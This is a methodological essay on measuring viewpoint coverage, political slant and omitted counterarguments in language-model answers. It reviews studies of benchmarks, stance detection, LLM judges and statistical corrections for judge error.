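Surveying 1,208 people for every new model would be slow and expensive. Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the ratings on the 15 political questions. They gave it a participant's written view and that person's ratings of other models' answers to the same question. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale. Averaging the person's other ratings was almost as accurate, with an error of 0.70.

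The main evidence for the automated version is a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores. The researchers replaced the human ratings of one model with predictions, recalculated the scores for all eight models, and repeated this for each model in turn. Seven models kept their human ratings in every run, so much of the agreement came from comparing human ratings with themselves. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation with the human ranking of only about 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first by predicted score and seventh by human score.

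The automated scores may still help a developer reject weak versions of a model before paying for a survey, as the researchers propose. They are not accurate enough to rank competitors. Developers also still need a survey when the questions change, because Gemini can't make predictions without people's views and ratings on each question.

### Why models with higher coverage may look more slanted

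The political questions came from a study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, who measured slant by asking readers what they perceived. They put 30 questions to 24 models and asked Americans to compare the anonymised answers head to head. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 assessments by 10,007 people. Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025) reports that on 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning.

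Some of the perceived slant probably came from omissions. Harrison describes an answer from an Alibaba model that favoured abolishing the death penalty and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, which readers saw as left-leaning. Wording may also matter. When the researchers told models to be neutral, the answers used words such as "balance" and "complex" more often, and readers found them less biased. Readers may have been responding to the additional arguments, the cautious tone or both.

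Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared viewpoint coverage with perceived neutrality for the seven models and 15 questions that both studies included. Models that represented more viewpoints tended to seem less neutral, with a correlation of −0.41 between the two measures. The model with the highest coverage, o4-mini, ranked as the second most slanted on the full slant leaderboard.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that a bland, centrist answer can seem neutral while representing hardly anyone, and that an answer which clearly states several views can look biased by comparison. Another possible explanation is the rating threshold. People may give a 5 to an answer that takes their side, while everyone may give a 3 to an answer that treats both sides fairly. The first answer would then have higher coverage because it is slanted. The gun-control scores fit this explanation, since the only model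 to score above zero did so by representing the majority who wanted stricter laws and a small group with a mixed view.

The correlation may be noise. With seven models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.89 to +0.50, so the data are compatible with a strong negative relationship, none, or a moderate positive one. The comparison gives a reason to measure coverage and perceived slant separately, but it doesn't establish that developers must trade one for the other.

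### How much each viewpoint should count

The two gun-control scores, 0.33 and 0.66, come from the same response. If each viewpoint y has a weight w(y), the general formula is

weighted coverage = (total weight of the viewpoints covered) / (total weight of all the viewpoints)

With equal weights, a rare viewpoint counts as much as a common one. This protects minority views, but it makes the score depend on how finely someone has divided the list of viewpoints. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence without any change in what people think. The duplicate birth-order entries increase a perspective's influence in this way.

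A more extreme case in OvertonBench is a question about gay conversion therapy, for which the algorithm found 13 viewpoints. Claude 3.7 Sonnet represented two of them, which gave it an unweighted score of 0.15 and a weighted score of 0.82. The other 11 viewpoints therefore belonged to 18% of roughly 60 participants, or about one person each. It is hard to see why an answer should have to satisfy each of those people separately.

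Weighting by popularity solves that problem. It also distinguishes responses that equal weights would score the same. On transgender rights, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 each represented one of three viewpoints, but GPT-4.1's weighted score was 0.17 and Llama's was 0.81. Xu and colleagues also favour accounting for prevalence. They considered requiring an even tone towards all sides, but dropped the idea because one side often dominates in mainstream society.

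The drawback of weighting arguments by popularity is that an answer loses little for omitting unpopular ones. If 80% of people support a policy, an answer that satisfies all of them and ignores its opponents scores 0.8. The weights also depend on whom the researchers survey, so weights from an American survey may be wrong for users in India. And an argument can be popular without being good. In ArgKP, 61 of the 105 matches to key points for banning homeschooling went to a single point, that schools develop social skills. An answer with only that point would cover 25% of the key points in favour of a ban, or 58% if key points were weighted by their number of matches, however weak the evidence for it was.

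The third option is to weight arguments by merit, so that omitting the strongest objection lowers the score more than omitting a weak one. This is closest to what a reader needs, and it would avoid rewarding false balance. But someone has to judge the merit, and a panel that considers cost objections to nuclear power weak would excuse a model for omitting them. If a language model sets the weights, it may share the partiality that the test is meant to detect.

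The most defensible way to detect hidden partiality is probably to choose arguments for the list on merit, then weight them equally. Reviewers from both sides can remove duplicates and plainly false claims, and record why they removed each one. If the evidence favors one side, the list will too, and a fair answer won't be penalized for reflecting that. The evaluator should also publish the popularity-weighted score and warn readers if it reverses the result.

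### Why coverage needs a measure of validity

A model can raise its coverage by listing every argument it can produce, good or bad. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with validity, the share of the response's own viewpoints that appear in the reference set:

coverage = (viewpoints in both the response and the list) / (viewpoints in the list)

validity = (viewpoints in both the response and the list) / (viewpoints in the response)

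Suppose the list for nuclear power has eight points. A response with six points, all on the list, has a coverage of 0.75 and a validity of 1. A response with 40 points, including all eight on the list, has a coverage of 1 and a validity of 0.2. Coverage alone would favour the second response, in which a reader would have to search for the serious arguments. Repeated points have to count only once, or a response could raise its validity by paraphrasing a single good argument. The OvertonScore includes no validity measure, so it does not directly penalise adding unsupported views.

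The list may omit valid points. Under DebateQA's list, the answer about managing animal populations would be scored as less valid for making a legitimate point. Before lowering a response's score, someone should read its unmatched points and add any good ones to the list. The evaluator then has to rescore every model against the longer list, because otherwise a model whose answers supplied the new points would have an advantage.

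Even together, the two measures can miss a one-sided answer. If the reference set has four points for nuclear power and four against, a response with only the four in favour has a validity of 1 and a coverage of 0.5. A response with two points from each side has the same scores. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to label every entry in the reference set with its stance and calculate coverage separately for each side.

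## Finding the arguments in a response and the side each supports

The evaluator next has to find which entries in the labelled reference set each response contains. A person can do this for ten responses, but not for the thousands in a large test. Stab and Gurevych (2016), in *Recognizing the Absence of Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Essays*, tried to automate a simpler version of this task. They wanted software that could warn students when an essay ignored the other side, and knew of no earlier system that did so.

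One study used 402 student essays, averaging about 18 sentences, in which annotators had already marked every argument and the side it supported. In 251 of the essays (62.4%), the writer gave no argument against their own position.

### Agreement beyond chance

Software can't learn to spot a missing argument if people don't agree on when one is missing. Three annotators therefore labelled 80 of the essays independently, and they agreed 90% of the time. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck, because most essays belong in the same category. *Kappa* is a measure of agreement that allows for luck:

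κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Two annotators who each labelled a random 62.4% of essays "no opposing argument" would agree on 0.624² + 0.376², or about 53%, of the essays. With observed agreement of 0.90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or about 0.79. Stab and Gurevych reported 0.786, using a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

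Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, so it can be modest even when raw agreement is high. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 92% agreement on Anthropic's even-handedness test, but if chance alone would have produced 82%, kappa would be only about 0.56.

### A system that read the connecting words

A program that labelled every essay "no opposing argument" would have been right 62.4% of the time. A simple rule that labelled an essay as containing an opposing argument if it included the word "Admittedly" or the phrase "argue that" was right 71.1% of the time. The trained classifier reached 75.6%, only 4.5 points better than the rule and well below the human figure of 90%.

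The classifier used individual words, grammatical patterns and a list of 47 phrases that signal contrast. When Stab and Gurevych removed the words or the contrast phrases, its performance fell significantly. They then read the essays that it misclassified every time. In 29 of them, it missed an opposing argument that the writer had included without any signal word. In another 14, it reported an opposing argument where there was none, and most of these essays used words such as "but" in another sense. The classifier had mostly learned the wording students use to introduce objections, so it missed objections introduced in other ways.

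The researchers also tried a full argument parser, a program that finds each argument in an essay and works out how the arguments relate. They compared the two systems by macro F1. For a single label, F1 combines precision P, the share of the system's uses of the label that are correct, with recall R, the share of true cases that it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The whole-essay classifier scored 0.710 and the parser 0.648. The parser probably scored lower because it had to get several steps right in a row. If three steps are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time.

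The whole-essay classifier can detect that an essay contains an objection, but not which objection it is or whether the writer took it seriously. Measuring balance requires both, so an evaluator needs the separate steps despite their errors.

### Five operations on one paragraph

Suppose a model answers the question about nuclear power stations like this:

> People disagree strongly about nuclear power. Reactors emit almost no carbon dioxide while they run, and they work on dark, windless evenings. Some say they cost too much, but prices fall as builders gain experience. Spent fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years. On balance, the country should build them.

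The evaluator splits the paragraph into statements, separates the arguments from everything else, matches each argument to a key point, labels its side, and marks it as asserted or dismissed. With four key points on the list (low emissions, steady supply, high cost and nuclear waste), the result is:

| Statement | Kind | Key point | Side | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few topics divide people like nuclear power | filler | – | – | – |
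| Reactors emit almost no carbon dioxide | argument | low emissions | for | asserted |
| They work on dark, windless evenings | argument | steady supply | for | asserted |
| They cost too much | argument | high cost | against | dismissed |
| Prices fall as builders gain experience | argument | not on the list | for | asserted |
| Spent fuel stays dangerous | argument | nuclear waste | against | asserted |
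| On balance, the country should build them | verdict | – | for | – |

The paragraph asserts two key points in favour and only one against, and it adds a rebuttal and a verdict in favour. A tally of mentions would not show this imbalance, because the paragraph mentions two key points on each side.

Splitting has to go below the level of the sentence, since two of the five sentences contain two arguments each. Language models do this badly by the usual measure. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) combined 33 datasets into 46 tasks that involve arguments. On one task, marking where each argument in a web post begins and ends, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had an F1 of 0.212. The scoring was harsh, because a passage that was off by one word counted as a miss. For most balance measurements it doesn't matter whether "some say" belongs to the argument about cost, though it matters a little if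 the evaluator wants to count the words in each argument.

Separating arguments from filler requires a definition of an argument, and researchers don't agree on one. In *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025) compared 17 datasets built for argument mining, the automatic extraction of arguments from text. Most define an argument by the presence of a claim, but their definitions of a claim differ. One dataset uses words such as "so", "if" and "but" as markers of an argument.

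The researchers trained four language classifiers, of the kind standard before chatbots, on these datasets. The classifiers did well on data like their training data and much worse on datasets they had not seen. They relied partly on what sentences were about, such as abortion or vaccines, instead of on how people argue. As in the earlier problem with "Admittedly", the classifiers had learned a shortcut that worked in one collection of texts.

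Evaluators can avoid some of the confusion by writing down what counts as an argument. A useful definition for measuring balance is a statement that gives the reader a reason to accept or reject the claim in question. By this definition, "France has drawn most of its electricity from nuclear power for decades" would be an argument in an answer about whether to build reactors, but not in a history of the French grid.

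### Matching arguments to key points

Until a few years ago, matching required a classifier trained on thousands of pairs of arguments and key points that people had labelled "match" or "no match". Evaluators now usually give a general-purpose language model the argument, the key point, a definition of a match and sometimes a few worked examples, and ask for a one-word answer. This requires no training data for a new topic, which helps evaluators who have just written their own reference set.

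Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan combine several of the operations. They give the judge a whole response and the topic's key points, and the judge labels each key point "yes", "dismissed" or "no". The response doesn't have to be split first, and the judge's input includes any rebuttal, even one that comes two paragraphs after the objection.

*ArgBench* tested eleven models, and GPT-4.1 did best. Adding four worked examples to the instructions raised its average score from 0.536 to 0.597 on argument mining, and from 0.607 to 0.664 on a group of tasks that includes key point matching and stance. Asking it to think step by step made almost no difference, so an evaluator with time to improve the prompt would do better to write examples.

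These averages are a poor guide to how well a model matches key points. The second group also includes marking the exact words that express an aspect of a topic, a task as exacting as marking where arguments begin and end. Ajjour and colleagues assigned a label at random when a model's answer contained no usable one. GPT-4.1 dates from early 2025, and current models are much stronger, so the scores are probably closer to a minimum than to what a good judge can do today.

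The reference answers used for scoring are another problem. For *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery*, Shi and Cocarascu (2026) asked annotators to recheck the test set of the extended ArgKP dataset. The annotators thought that only 68.3% of the arguments assigned to a key point expressed its reasoning, compared with 85.7% when an off-the-shelf language model wrote its own key points and grouped the arguments under them. On one topic, the annotators also rechecked the arguments labeled as matching no key point and found a match for about two-thirds of them.

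The model's task was easier because it could choose key points to suit its groups, whereas an evaluator's judge has to use a fixed list. The main comparison also used only one annotator per topic. Even so, a judge that disagrees with this dataset may well be right. *ArgCMV* (2025) compared language models with trained systems at writing key points for the same collection. GPT-4o-mini, with no special training, scored about 64 for similarity to the official key points, against 71 for the best trained system. Given the quality of the official key points, the seven-point gap may not mean that GPT-4o-mini's were worse.

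Overlapping key points also make matching harder. Shi and Cocarascu's annotators considered nearly half of the key points redundant. They reduced five key points in favour of mandatory childhood vaccination to two: vaccination saves lives, and children should not suffer from preventable diseases. A judge can't consistently choose between "saves lives" and "prevents the spread of disease" if an argument makes both points. The evaluator should let an argument match more than one key point, or merge the overlapping key points.

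### Right side, wrong key point

*PERSPECTRA* tested whether models could match a reworded opinion to the original. It took short opinions from Kialo and had GPT-4o expand each one into about 100 words in the style of a Reddit comment. Other models then had to pick the original opinion from a list of all those on the topic. The best model chose the exact opinion 85.4% of the time and an opinion on the correct side 95.0% of the time. People chose the exact opinion 90.6% of the time and one on the correct side 94.3% of the time.

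About two-thirds of that model's mistakes were therefore between opinions on the same side. For example, one text expanded from the opinion that hunting helps conservation covered both how trophy hunting pays for conservation and how it brings money to local people. Models matched it to the opinion that hunting benefits local communities. Such a mistake does not change the number of arguments on each side, but it can make a key point look missing when it isn't, so counts for each side are more reliable than claims about any one key point.

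Counting arguments without a list is much less reliable. In another of the benchmark's tests, models had to count the distinct opinions in a passage. The best model got the exact number only 36.2% of the time, compared with 44.0% for people. On the 47 passages that all 12 models got wrong, 71.5% of the wrong answers were too high, usually because a model had counted a rephrased opinion as a new one. An evaluator who only counts arguments would give a response extra credit for repeating an argument in different words.

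### Deciding which side a statement supports

When an argument matches a key point, it takes the side the evaluator gave that key point in advance. Arguments that aren't on the list, such as the one about falling prices, need stance detection, which automatically labels the side a text supports. The prompt for this has to state the full claim, not just the topic. For example, "Nuclear power is safer than coal but slower to build than wind" is hard to label as for or against "nuclear power", but a little easier to label as for or against "this country should build new nuclear power stations".

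People often disagree about which side a single statement supports. For *Beyond Polarization* (2026), four graduate students labelled 40 statements as opposing, neutral or supporting. All four agreed on only 37.5% of them (kappa = 0.397). The researchers then compared each student's labels, and the language model's, with the consensus of the other three students. In 94% of the comparisons, the model was at least as close to that consensus as the student was. This result is weaker than it appears because the students were not close to each other.

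When people agree more with each other, a model can fall short of that level of agreement. *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026) compared two people and a language model on sentences from reporting on the war in Ukraine. The two people had a kappa of 0.77 with each other, but only 0.62 and 0.58 with the model, Microsoft's Phi-4. Phi-4 is small, so a stronger judge might close the gap, but an evaluator shouldn't assume so without checking.

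Evaluators agree much better when they average over many statements. In *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (2026), three language models rated 6,858 quotations from scientific articles on a seven-band scale. Their agreement on single quotations was 0.762 by Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can give partial credit for near misses. Hedged quotations were the hardest to rate. When the researchers combined the ratings for each article, the models' scores correlated at 0.96 to 0.97.

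Averaging cancels out random errors, but not an error that every judge makes.

Small errors in rating stance can also change whether a response counts as leaning to one side. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared ratings of 200 model responses by people and by three language models. The median of the three models' ratings was within one point of the human consensus for 95.0% of responses, but on the same side of neutral for only 80.5%. Most of these disagreements were probably about whether a response leaned at all, and few about which way. The reported share of answers that lean left would still differ noticeably depending on whether the models or the people rated them.

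### Longer texts

A chatbot's answer can be several hundred words long, and it may be hard to tell which side it supports overall. *Journalism-Guided Agentic In-Context Learning for News Stance Detection* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in 2,000 Korean news articles on 47 issues. Two trained annotators labelled each article as supportive, neutral or oppositional, and separately labelled its headline, opening, conclusion and quotations.

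Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best of the language models that were simply asked, with 66.1% accuracy. Adding stance labels for the parts of each article can help a lot, but only if the labels are good. Gemini's best accuracy rose only to 67.8% with labels predicted by a smaller trained model, but reached 77.8% with the annotators' own labels.

The errors were also lopsided. Without the extra labels, Gemini misclassified more than half of the 323 supportive articles, calling 128 neutral and 48 oppositional. If a judge recognises one side's arguments more easily, a balanced set of answers will seem to favour that side.

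The exact figures probably don't apply to a current judge reading a chatbot's answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash is now an old model, and news articles often express their stance indirectly, through quotations, which chatbots' answers rarely do.

### "Some say X, but..."

Concessions are the hardest case for every method so far. In a concession, a writer raises a point from the other side and then argues against it, as the nuclear answer does with cost. A judge can mistake the conceded point for the writer's own position and get the side of the whole passage wrong. It can also get the side right but count the conceded point as one the writer asserted, which makes a one-sided answer look balanced.

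*PERSPECTRA* tested for the first mistake by giving models paragraphs that combined several arguments from one debate and asking which side most of the arguments supported. GPT-4o scored highest among the models, at 76.4%, while people scored 85.6%. Every model failed on the same 34 of the 500 paragraphs, and 20 of those (59%) had a clear concession followed by a rebuttal. In the examples about legalising cannabis, the arguments opened with a concession that the drug carries health risks or that taxes on it could be high, followed by a rebuttal that legalisation would undercut the black market and reduce imprisonment. The models often labelled these paragraphs as opposing legalisation.

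The 59% figure doesn't prove that concessions caused the failures. If half of all the paragraphs contained one, 59% would be unremarkable. But the mistakes went in the direction we would expect if the opening words had misled the models, and the 2016 classifier also made mistakes on this kind of passage. The models in this test are also old, and current ones probably do better.

To identify a rebuttal, the judge has to work out how a statement affects the one before it, which can require knowledge of the subject. A list of signal words such as "but" is not enough. "Critics point to the price. Korean builders have cut it by half" rebuts the critics without using "but", while "nuclear power is not only clean but also reliable" uses the word to add a second argument for the same side.

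Some concessions are also unclear to people. Compare these two sentences:

- "Some say reactors cost too much, but prices fall as builders gain experience."
- "Reactors cost a great deal, but a stable climate is worth the money."

The first sentence denies the objection, while the second accepts it but argues that something else matters more. Under a rule that an argument is dismissed when the writer mentions it only to rebut it, the first is clearly a dismissal, but the second could be labelled either way. A reader of the second does learn that reactors are expensive, so it seems best to count a point as asserted if the response leaves it standing as true, and to keep a separate tally of points that the response accepts but treats as outweighed. The evaluator has to write down whichever rule they use, with examples of both kinds, before labelling starts. Unclear cases like these may be one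 reason Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's two human annotators agreed on only 78% of the points that their judge had marked as dismissed, compared with 92% of those it had marked "yes".

### What to leave to the judge and what to check by hand

A good language model can be trusted to find plainly stated arguments from a clean list of key points and identify which side each supports, as long as the results are averaged over many responses. Even for these arguments, people should check a sample of the model's labels, but they don't need to read every response.

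Dismissals need much more human attention. They are rarer than assertions, so a random sample may contain only a handful. The evaluator should therefore deliberately sample more. With 50 dismissals and 80% agreement, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. People should also read the arguments that matched nothing on the list, any hedged passages that two judges label differently, and every response the evaluator intends to quote as an example of bias.

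Researchers should report the checks separately for each side, because a judge that misses 10% of the arguments on both sides distorts a balance score far less than one that misses 5% on one side and 15% on the other. An easy way to look for such a difference is to write a few dozen concessions in mirror-image pairs, such as "Some say reactors cost too much, but prices are falling" and "Some say reactors are getting cheaper, but the latest ones ran billions over budget". A judge that marks the conceded point as dismissed in the first and asserted in the second shouldn't be used to score balance yet.

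## Detecting missing counterarguments and allowing for error

A judge who reads a false claim about nuclear waste can check it, but a judge can notice that a response never mentions waste only by knowing what the response might have included. Reiter (2026) describes the same difficulty for generated text in general in *Dont ignore omissions!*. Researchers find false statements by splitting a text into claims and checking each one, but to find omissions they need someone who knows which content mattered to the reader. Reiter suspects that this difficulty is one reason researchers neglect omissions. A quick search of the papers from a leading language-technology conference in 2025 found 96 that mentioned hallucination and none that mentioned omission.

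Language models can fail to notice missing text even when given the complete version. For *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, gave 14 models both versions, and asked which lines were missing. The best model averaged an F1 of 71%. When the researchers instead inserted foreign lines into the poems and code, the three models they tested scored at least 86% at identifying them. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved the models' scores on omissions by 35.7% on average. The researchers attribute the difficulty to the way language models attend to pieces of text, since a gap contains nothing to attend to.

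Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, which matters here because a lopsided answer may lack only one objection. Current models are much stronger than the old ones in this test, but researchers found a similar weakness in LLM judges in 2026.

### Judges that missed omissions in clinical notes

AI scribes listen to a medical consultation and draft the note for the patient's record. Published audits have found that omissions make up more than half of the scribes' errors. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether an LLM judge could catch these omissions. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with a sound note and a copy containing a single error. The error was a missing fact from the consultation in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the other 202.

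The experiment used eight versions of the judge, which differed in whether the prompt mentioned missing information, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and how many times it answered. When the error was an added or altered fact, the judge rated the flawed note below the same note without the error 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. When a fact was missing, it did so only 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would achieve 50%. In practice there is no error-free note to compare against. When rating single notes, the judge versions most likely to flag omissions flagged about 41% of the notes with an omission and 32% of the error-free ones.

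Rewording the prompt, taking more votes and letting software optimise the prompt did not produce a usable detector. Listing the facts in the consultation and then asking whether each one appears in the note worked better than asking one open question. On a held-out set, a judge that gave one overall score rated the flawed note lower 57% of the time. Adding the list of facts to its prompt raised this to 63%, and asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 79%.

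Fox and colleagues had also built their test by listing facts, so the fact-by-fact method might have performed better because it resembled the test. However, differently worded instructions of the same kind did equally well, which counts against that explanation. A doctor who did not know which judge had reached which conclusion also sided with the fact-by-fact method in all ten disputes they reviewed, though the doctor was one of the authors. The most sensitive version caught only 37% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6% of the sound ones.

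For arguments, this means asking about each key point separately, as Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan do, instead of asking a judge whether an answer is complete. Evaluators should also expect partial omissions to be harder to detect. The same version of the judge caught 53% of omissions when no trace of the fact remained, but only 7% when the note restated the fact elsewhere. An answer about nuclear power can leave a similar trace by including the phrase "despite the expense" without ever arguing that reactors cost too much.

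Other parts of the result apply less well to arguments. The judge can check a consultation note against a transcript, but no document establishes what an answer about nuclear power should contain, so the judge depends on a reference set that people can dispute. Reference sets are short, though, which makes an omission easier to detect. The judge had about 38 facts to check per note, so average coverage was 95.3% for sound notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission, a difference too small to be much use. If a side has five key points, omitting one lowers that side's coverage from 100% to 80%.

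The quality of the list matters too. One method in the study listed about 62 facts per consultation without vetting them and flagged 98.7% of the sound notes as incomplete. A judge that invents its own list of missing arguments is likely to have the same problem, since every answer leaves something out.

### Three ways to compare a response with its sources

In *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of automating the check. Each method takes a set of background texts and sorts their relevant statements into those that the response covers and those that it leaves out. The score is

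S = covered / (covered + left out)

In one example, two sources disagree about whether Microsoft Office 2013 works on Windows Server 2022, and the response gives only the view that it does.

The *entailment* method breaks all the texts into single statements, drops the irrelevant ones, and uses a language model to check, pair by pair, whether the truth of one statement would guarantee the truth of the other. The response's claim that Office runs on the server entails the same claim in a source, so the method counts that claim as covered. Nothing in the response entails the opposite claim, so it counts as missing. The number of comparisons, 2RC + C(C − 1) for R statements in the response and C in the sources, grows quickly and reaches 1,470 when R is 10 and C is 30. The model is also given each pair without its context, which leads to mistakes.

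The *question-and-answer* method turns the texts into questions, answers each question from every text, and compares the answers. When asked whether Office works on the server, the model answers "yes" from the response and one source but "no" from the other source, so the response is missing the "no" answer. This method takes fewer comparisons, and the model can use the whole text to find each answer. But it sometimes produces questions irrelevant to what the user wanted to know, such as one about Windows 11 in this example.

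In the *direct* method, one model receives the user's question, the sources and the response, and lists what the response covers and what it misses.

Dejl and colleagues tested all three methods with five open-weight models. They used 1,200 responses to questions on which Wikipedia passages contradict each other, and 500 sets of synthetic texts with similar conflicts. For the Wikipedia questions, people had already labelled whether each response used both passages, one or neither. A method was right if it gave a score of 1 for both, between 0 and 1 for one, and 0 for neither. Averaged over both datasets, the direct method with its best model matched the labels at a rate of 0.85, compared with 0.81 for question-and-answer. The entailment method did worse than both with every model. The researchers also read each method's full output for 50 of the Wikipedia responses and found no errors in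 88% of cases for the direct method, 66% for question-and-answer and 48% for entailment.

The direct method probably did well because the model could consider everything at once. The other two have several steps, so errors can build up, as they probably did in Stab and Gurevych's parser. But the direct method depends more on the choice of model. Its average performance had a standard deviation of 0.044 across the five models, compared with 0.009 for question-and-answer. With long texts, it sometimes failed to match statements that meant the same thing in different words. It also produces only two lists, without showing which statement in the response matched which one in the sources.

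The direct method probably succeeded where open questions about clinical notes failed because Dejl and colleagues made the model write out what was covered and what was missing, while the clinical judges gave one verdict on a whole note. The Wikipedia passages were also short. The test allowed a wide margin of error, since a response that used one of the two passages could score 0.1 or 0.9 and still count as right. It therefore shows that the direct method can usually detect that something is missing, but not that it can measure how much.

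Scores from different methods aren't comparable. In a test of several models' answers to questions from a Reddit forum, the most comprehensive model scored 0.83 with the direct method and 0.71 with the question-and-answer method, which picks out more small facts.

An evaluator who already has a list of key points can skip most of these steps. They can give the judge the response and the list, and ask whether each point is present, with a quotation for every point it marks as present. The quotations make false matches easy to find, but someone still has to read the response to find points the judge missed.

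### Arguments left out of answers and news reports

In *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics*, Chang, Tomanek and colleagues (2024) studied missing arguments in chatbot answers. They gave a chatbot one to three arguments on each side of a question, taken from the ProCon site, and asked it to present them all. They counted it as a coverage error if the answer left one out entirely. Because the researchers supplied the arguments, there was little room for dispute about what each answer should contain. The majority verdict of outside annotators matched the researchers' labels 94% of the time.

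The simplest detector checked how many of the words in the supplied arguments reappeared in the answer. It scored each side separately and kept the lower score, so a full account of one side couldn't make up for a thin account of the other. The best detector was a language model trained on examples with artificial errors. Given one answer with a dropped argument and one without, it ranked them correctly 90.5% of the time, compared with 79.5% for word matching. On ambiguous errors, such as dropping half an argument or presenting it on the wrong side, the trained detector was right only 75.6% of the time, and word matching did better. The models are several generations old, but half-missing arguments are likely to remain harder to detect than wholly missing ones.

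News reports don't come with an agreed list of points to cover, so in *Filling the Blanks*, Jaradat, Zhang and Li (2026) derived one from other outlets' coverage of the same event. They pooled the statements from all the reports, had a model pick out the important ones, and treated any that a report left out as possible cherry-picking.

The model was trained and tested on 3,346 examples from 82 events, which a professor and nine doctoral students labelled for importance. A small language model that saw only the statement had an F1 of 0.62 at recognising important statements. Adding 100 words from a neutral outlet's report raised this to 0.87, and the best trained model reached about 0.89. A summary of one left-leaning and one right-leaning report worked about as well as a neutral report. That is encouraging for evaluators, who may find it easier to recruit a partisan from each side than someone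 both sides consider neutral.

These figures are for recognising important statements, which is only part of finding what a report left out. The researchers had also removed the examples on which their annotators disagreed most. The number of statements each outlet omitted correlated only weakly with two published ratings of its bias (0.28 and 0.32, neither statistically significant). The ratings also reflect an outlet's choice of words, and a reporter may leave out a fact for lack of space.

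An evaluator could pool the answers of several chatbots in the same way. This would reveal an argument that one model leaves out and the others include, but not one that they all leave out. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found many viewpoints that none of their eight models represented.

### Planting an omission

The most direct way to find out whether a score responds to omissions is to create some:

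1. Collect or write answers that contain every key point on the list, and have people confirm that they do.
2. Make a copy of each answer with one counterargument removed, and another copy with one supporting argument removed.
3. Have someone else check that the argument is really gone and that the text still reads naturally.
4. Make control copies, some with an unrelated sentence removed and some with an argument reworded but not changed in meaning.
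5. Score all the versions without telling the judge which is which.

If the list has four key points on each side, removing one point from one side should cut that side's coverage from 100% to 75% and leave the other side's unchanged. The control copies should score the same as the originals. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), a method for detecting facts missing from meeting summaries, was tested with similar controls on 80 matched pairs.

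The third step requires more checking than one might expect. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared somewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by taking an answer with no errors and adding an unused argument to the list of arguments it was supposed to cover. This created an omission without changing the answer's text. The same approach would work with a chatbot's ordinary answers, as long as someone checks that the answer doesn't already include the added argument.

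Their results also show the main weakness of planted omissions. The trained detector ranked answers correctly about 99% of the time when the omissions were artificial, but 90.5% of the time when the chatbot had made them. The detector had trained on artificial errors, which may explain part of the difference. Natural omissions may also be less clear-cut, as when a chatbot merges two arguments and loses most of one. A judge should therefore have to pass the planted test before use, but it may still miss natural omissions.

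### A gap that the judge created

The planted test gives two numbers for each side of the question. *Sensitivity*, also called recall, is how often the judge finds a point that is present in the answers. *Specificity* is how often it reports an absent point as absent.

Suppose a model's answers contain 60% of the key points on each side of the nuclear question. The judge never reports a point that isn't there, but it finds 95% of the points in favour and only 80% of the points against, perhaps because objections tend to appear in concessions. Measured coverage will be 0.60 × 0.95 = 57% for the points in favour and 0.60 × 0.80 = 48% for the points against. The evaluator would report a nine-point lean towards nuclear power that does not exist, and collecting more answers would make this false result look more certain without correcting it.

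In general, if θ is the true coverage of one side, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity, the judge will on average report a coverage of

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

The first term is the points that are present and that the judge finds. The second is the points that are absent but that it reports anyway. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges. In the nuclear example the specificity is 1, so the corrected figures are 0.57/0.95 and 0.48/0.80, both 60%. If the judge also reported 5% of the absent points on each side as present, the uncorrected figures would be 59% and 50%. The corrected figures would then be (0.59 − 0.05)/0.90 and (0.50 − 0.05)/0.75, again both 60%.

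A judge that makes errors at the same rates on both sides won't create a gap, but it will shrink a real one. Applying the formula for p to each side and subtracting gives

reported gap = (q₀ + q₁ − 1) × true gap

With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, a real gap of 20 points would appear as 15.

### How many answers people have to read

Nobody knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly. People have to estimate them by labelling a sample, and this adds uncertainty of its own. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected coverage as approximately

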